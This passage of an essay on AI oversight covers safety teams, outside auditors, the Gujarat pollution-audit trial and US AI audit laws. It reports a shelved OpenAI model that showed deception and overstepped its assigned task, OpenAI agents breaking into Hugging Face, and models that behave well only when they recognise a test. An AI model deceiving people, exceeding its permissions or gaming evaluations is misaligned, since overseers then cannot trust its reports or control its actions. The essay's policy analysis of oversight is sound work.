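In May 2025 NPR reported, based on company documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments for new features on apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. These assessments cover threats to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or violent content. Previously, human reviewers generally had to approve a feature. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and how to address them. The same team then confirms that it has taken those steps.

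Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions and would automate only low-risk ones, keeping human experts for novel and complex issues. A reviewer who no longer has to approve hundreds of trivial changes has more time for the dangerous ones. However, documents obtained by NPR showed that Meta was also considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. He said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. If he is right, Meta already had the paper assurance that Power described and was about to rely on it more.

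In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 according to the New York Times. Michel Protti, who runs privacy and compliance for its products, told staff that the company was moving from manual reviews to more automated ones. The automation therefore saved labour as well as time, and at least some of the freed reviewers left instead of moving on to harder cases.

Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the software misses more than the reviewers did. The company could find out by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals without seeing the software's decision. The plan is only indirect evidence about frontier safety teams, because reviewing a new Instagram feature is much more routine than searching for dangerous abilities in a new model, and throughput targets should do the least damage to routine work.

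### Targets, pay and computing power

No frontier developer appears to have published a target for how many models its safety team must review, a limit on the cost per model, or a formula for safety staff's bonuses. Many employees own shares in their company, so they profit from its commercial success with or without such targets. That gives safety staff some reason to welcome a quick release, but also a reason to prevent a disaster that would hurt the share price.

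The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its new "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything like that amount. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it, spreading its work across the company. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, criticised OpenAI for putting too little effort into preparing for its next models, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI's leaders replied that they would delay releases if needed to meet their safety standard.

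A promise of computing power is easier to check than most, since anyone with access to the records can compare what a team requested with what it received. Outsiders lack that access and cannot always tell even whether a team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

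Nearly all the public evidence about these teams comes from company statements, leaks and the accounts of departing staff, and each source has its own bias. OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o only after the failure had become public. People who contact a newspaper about short deadlines are likely to be unhappier than those who don't. Former employees may have a grievance or want to protect friends still at the company. No public data on safety teams is comparable to the patent office's records of its examiners. The most useful missing figures are probably how often safety teams recommend delaying or cancelling a release and how often managers agree.

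### The model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI has taken the slower course in at least one prominent case. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

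Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive for OpenAI. The company had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But OpenAI had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before the cancellation. Customers did not have to wait long for a replacement, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

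The leaked complaints about short tests and the account of a cancelled launch can both be accurate, since they are 17 months apart and much changed in between. OpenAI would probably not have cancelled a launch in April 2025 over the kind of evidence that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because at that time it used its deception tests mainly to track progress. It promised to change this after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and the new rule may have strengthened the safety team's position. A formal power to stop launches was not enough by itself, since a committee of OpenAI's board had been able to delay releases on safety grounds since September 2024, and the sycophantic update was still released seven months later.

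Outside pressure had also grown. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later announced that it was slowing its AI development. Little more than a week before that announcement, according to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned that the Senate would act if AI companies did not slow down. OpenAI also delayed an earlier Astra model because of its "critical" hacking ability. After the Hugging Face attack, releasing a model known to exceed its instructions could have been disastrous for both the company and the public. In terms of the earlier example, the company's own expected losses had risen, so its threshold for waiting had moved closer to the public's.

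California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gave safety staff some additional support by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A safety team can therefore warn managers that ignoring the framework would be illegal, although the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the revenue from a new model. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices met the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

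Customers' interests also matched the safety team's. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want the agent to deceive its staff or open applications without permission. GPT-4o was the harder test, because its users liked the fault. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a safety team's findings can stop a launch when the fault is frightening, the company is under scrutiny and customers would probably object too. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a dangerous model were popular and the company faced no scrutiny.

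OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the shelving, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called this an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. Given its recent record, OpenAI has an obvious interest in looking careful, but an admission of slower releases is also unwelcome to customers and investors. The claim would be easier to assess if OpenAI gave the length of each delay and the finding that caused it.

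### Three dismissals

Three days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model, news broke that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

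OpenAI maintains that the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers raising safety concerns. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations of its rules on information. It did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

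The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that the company was writing its policies as the work went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood. Balesni, they said, was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, which he could hardly do without talking to outsiders. He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

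Wang, by contrast, had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor.

Korbak also wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. METR declined to comment.

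The public record is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish details, such as protecting former employees' privacy or the information it says they mishandled. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and they know only what the company told them. Both accounts could also be partly true. If the rules were changing weekly, someone could break one by doing what colleagues had considered normal a month before.

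An employee who cannot find out exactly what the three dismissed staff did wrong has a reason to avoid outside evaluators, even if the dismissals were fair. Korbak and colleagues warned that employees no longer knew where the line was and had become afraid to speak. A research leader at OpenAI replied in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The FAA inspector Bobby Boutris could at least take his evidence against his own agency to a federal office. California's AI law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but that list does not include METR.

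The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which became one of its embedded evaluators in November. The fear of restrictions is harder to rule out, because OpenAI limited Apollo Research's conversations with staff. It is not publicly known whether the dismissals influenced those limits.

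## Changing who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the plans for AI

A safety team depends on its employer for its budget, an audit firm on its client for fees, and an embedded evaluator on its host for access. An obvious remedy is for somebody else to choose and pay the examiner. The best evidence on whether this works comes from a two-year randomised trial that four economists ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In every existing audit market they knew of, the auditee hired its auditor directly.

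### Audits that cost less than the tests

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants, some of them in the two most polluted industrial clusters in India. In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that inspections were failing and ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

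The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. The board could decertify an auditor for false reports, and a plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old rules during the trial paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The board's staff considered the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners sued to end the audits, complaining that the board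 did not follow up on them, but lost.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. Random assignment. The researchers allocated an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
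2. Central payment. A common pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the average cost of the tests and left a small profit.
3. Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure 20 per cent of the readings again, in the same places and by the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings it would cover.
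4. Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

To score an auditor, the researchers took the difference between each reading and its back-check, divided it by the standard deviation of the back-checks for that pollutant, and averaged the results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored zero.

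Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants were not warned, and their pay did not depend on the results, so the researchers could see how accurate ordinary audits were.

### What the back-checks found

The most striking result was for soot and dust from boilers, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, with 73 per cent of all plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. If plants had cut their emissions just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have clustered in that band too. This threshold effect is much clearer than the one at the FDA, because a second measurement shows the actual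 emissions of the plants reported just under the limit.

The new system removed most of the difference between the auditors' reports and the back-checks. The figures below cover eight air and water pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

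If auditors erred only in the plants' favour, about a third of the readings they reported as within the limit were false under the old system, compared with one in twelve under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39 per cent of plants just below the limit for soot and dust, while back-checks found 14 per cent in that range.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The same firms behaved like Bevan and Hood's "reactive gamers", who cheat when they have a reason and an opportunity.

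Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, since capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues had reason to think those readings were genuine, because these plants had long records of violations.

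The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better information evidently changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely.

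### Why the four changes are hard to separate

The trial had too few plants to test each change separately, but two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint that at least two of the changes mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other plants under that system. Extra income does not explain the results, because firms working under both systems had the same extra money whichever plant they were auditing.

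The changes are also likely to work best together. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor can collect the higher fee and invent the readings. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor cannot afford to do the work.

In the earlier example based on Prendergast's model, an examiner who is right 90 per cent of the time and has no fee at stake will stay honest if someone checks 11 per cent of clean reports, so Gujarat's 20 per cent would be more than enough. But if an adverse report can lose the examiner a client, checking 20 per cent is enough only when that loss is less than 8 per cent of the penalty for being caught.

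### Bond ratings and exhaust tests

Changes in who paid credit rating agencies created a natural experiment in the 1970s. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was limited to bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit.

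A change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so the new source of income is the likely cause. But the comparison cannot show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

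When drivers choose where to have their vehicles tested but prices are restricted, testing stations can compete for customers by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million exhaust-emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because station owners decide where to open, but it suggests that fixing auditors' fees could backfire if auditees still choose their auditors.

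### The American rules of 2026

No American law, bill or agreement on AI auditors is known to include pay for accuracy. The table compares the main ones with the other three changes made in Gujarat.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement, auditors due by 31 December | The company | The company | None known |
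| California SB 813 | Law, voluntary for companies, criteria due by 2028 | The company | The company may pay | None required |
| California AB 1405 | Law, register due by 2029 | The company | The company may pay | None routine, but the state can investigate complaints |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | Probably the developer | None known |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law, voluntary for companies | Unclear, but the state approves up to five bodies | Not known | None known |
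| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Unclear, but the federal government licenses the auditors | Not known | None known |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Unclear, but the federal government licenses the auditors | Not known | None known |
| Anthropic's bill | Draft, under revision | Unclear, with no licence needed | Not known | None known |

The White House accord has the nearest deadline. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

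California passed two laws on 9 September. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems. No company has to hire one. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In Gujarat, however, part of the problem was that the market rate did not cover the cost of the tests. A disappointed company could also hire someone else next time.

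The second law has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to join a public register from 2029. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to build, and must disclose important gaps in the evidence they received. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, but allows it as soon as the audit ends. The FAA inspector who joined Southwest two weeks after leaving the agency shows why legislators might have kept the longer ban.

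Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must "retain" an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits begin a year later.

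*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these laws and the federal proposals. It reports that auditors in Illinois must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. The phrase probably refers to financial ties other than the audit fee, since it is hard to see how it could exclude the fee if the developer pays it.

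Connecticut's pilot, passed in May, lets companies volunteer for assessment and use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This legal benefit is a useful incentive to take part, but it also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient assessor. Under California's more cautious SB 813, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive.

The two federal proposals would go further than the state laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. The draft Great American AI Act, released in June, would also have assessments every six months, with CAISI licensing the IVOs, and would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This protection could help an evaluator publish a finding that a developer dislikes, but it would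 also remove one penalty for careless work. A licence limits which auditors a company can hire, but the company still chooses among them. Gujarat's auditors were all certified, and some still made up their readings.

The bill Anthropic circulated privately in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues say it would allow government action only when an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Plants in Gujarat that slightly exceeded the pollution limit rarely faced severe penalties, and they did not clean up. A developer whose evaluation found a serious danger below the bill's threshold might also leave it unfixed.

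### A common fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, propose a compulsory fund so that companies would no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. Legislators would require companies to pay into it in advance, on a sliding scale based on the size and complexity of the work. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them.

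To win an assignment, an evaluator would submit a plan stating what it would test, how, and what access it needed. A committee would first reject plans that fell short on expertise, security or staffing, and then compare the costs of the rest. It would spread the work through competition or rotation. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would receive payment as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever they found.

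Part of the fund would form a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work. The body that qualifies evaluators would also review random cases, high-risk cases and cases that had drawn credible complaints. Evaluators who did well in these reviews would be more likely to win future work. The plan therefore includes a version of all four changes made in Gujarat, although it rewards accuracy indirectly.

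The plan for AI differs from the Gujarat trial in two ways that could cause trouble. Evaluators who met a quality standard would compete partly on cost, whereas auditors in the trial could not win work by charging less. English police forces bought forensic tests in much the same way after 2008, and their suppliers later complained that prices had fallen too low. The plan would also pay evaluators in stages, which gives them some reason to hurry the last stage. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug companies pay the FDA as a model, but those fees came with review deadlines, and drugs approved just before a deadline may have been less safe. A flat fee based on the cost of thorough testing, with no bonus for speed, would avoid both problems.

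American public companies already pay compulsory fees of this kind to help fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. A voluntary fund would be less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, but the board relies on Meta to replenish the money.

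In January, a larger group, including contributors from METR, Apollo Research and many other organisations, took a more cautious position in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls for alternatives to auditee-pays to be "urgently explored", but none of its eight recommended next steps would change who pays. It instead proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It also recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and asks for money from companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to check the quality of audits.

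This would be easier to introduce than a compulsory fund, and it would add something like back-checks. But if companies still choose and pay their auditors, the checks will have to be much more frequent, or the penalties much harsher, to outweigh the auditors' fear of losing a client.

### Measuring an AI hazard twice

The trial in Gujarat depended on being able to repeat measurements. A plant's wastewater changes from day to day, but a second sample shows fairly well whether the first auditor was honest. Some AI tests can also be repeated. If a developer keeps a copy of the model and its settings, another team can rerun a standard test of hacking ability and compare the scores.

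A back-check can't catch a hazard that nobody tested for, because there is no reading to compare. If neither the evaluator nor the back-checker considers whether a model might sabotage its own safety research, their reports will agree and both will be wrong. Gujarat's auditors had a list of pollutants and a legal limit for each, whereas Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that some AI risks still lack reliable methods of measurement. They want evaluators to be free to report that the evidence is insufficient.

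Two independent searches can show roughly how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which implies a total of 20. The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two samples. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike. If the second team's 10 flaws were all among the first team's 12, the estimated total would be 12 and nothing would appear to be missing, even if the true number were 20. Random assignment would therefore work better with evaluators who have different methods and backgrounds.

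Another option is to test evaluators with planted flaws. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them, an idea they take from forensic laboratory testing. For instance, an administrator could train a copy of a model to behave badly in certain circumstances and see whether the evaluator notices. This would reveal careless work on known kinds of hazard, but an evaluator good at finding planted flaws might still miss a new kind of hazard.

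The small number of frontier developers is less of an obstacle if back-checkers sample individual tests rather than whole audits. The trial sampled individual readings, of which its auditors filed more than 13,000 in two years. An AI audit may also contain hundreds of separate tests and judgements, so a back-checker could repeat a fifth of those in every audit. If the six companies in the accord each had two audits a year, back-checking a fifth of the audits would mean only two or three checks, too few to compare evaluators.

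Unannounced checks would be harder to carry out in AI. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution-control equipment for the day, but the back-checkers arrived unannounced. An AI developer has to provide access, so it will usually know about an evaluation in advance, and a model that recognises a test may behave well for both the evaluator and the back-checker. Records of the model's ordinary use would help if the back-checker could choose which ones to examine.

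### Cost, scarce experts and control of the fund

Proper audits cost more, and the trial paid auditors nearly twice the usual price. Duflo and colleagues estimated the total extra cost, including the plants' spending on pollution control, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but warned that both figures relied on strong assumptions. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because the value of preventing a rare disaster is too uncertain.

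The largest developers can afford back-checks. A fifth of what Anthropic plans to invest alongside Accenture would buy about $40 million of them a year. The cost is a more serious concern for small companies. Kalkar and colleagues would charge these companies less and exempt low-risk uses, so a company that uses AI to screen job applicants might need an evaluation but one that uses it to draft emails would not.

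A shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. Gujarat had more interested audit firms than the plants under the new system needed. Few people can evaluate frontier AI, and many of them move in the same social and professional circles as the developers' staff. Having experts repeat each other's work also leaves fewer of them available for first evaluations. Random assignment could make matters worse by sending a biology specialist to examine a model's hacking skills.

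The fund could limit this problem by assigning evaluators at random only among those qualified for the job, and by paying to train new ones. It could also keep an evaluator at the same company for more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits in which learning about the client takes time. Back-checks would still reduce the number of first evaluations. They seem worthwhile anyway if AI evaluators are anything like Gujarat's auditors under the old system, whose reports of compliance were wrong about a third of the time. The case is less clear if AI evaluators are already mostly reliable, and only a round of back-checks would show whether they are.

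The fund is risky because whoever controls it could influence every evaluator at once. At present, a company that punishes a critical evaluator affects only its own audits. A fund administrator who favoured the industry, or gave in to a politician, could quietly stop assigning work to all the strictest evaluators. CAISI's recent history makes political pressure easy to imagine. Kalkar and colleagues would give companies and evaluators no vote on assignments, set fixed terms for committee members and have outsiders audit the accounts every year. These precautions are sensible, but the committee would still have much discretion.

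The leaders of Gujarat's board approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. From March 2015, software assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither the board's officials nor the auditors could influence the match. Plants paid a fixed price. The plan also had academic experts recheck auditors' work, but 3ie and J-PAL do not mention a bonus for accuracy. An AI fund could also use random selection by computer, once the committee had decided who was qualified. This would not keep the back-checkers independent, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits could shrink over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

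Officials could introduce some of these changes without waiting for a fund. California's agency has until 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs, and could probably make regular retesting a condition of designation. AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, so a back-checker could examine it.
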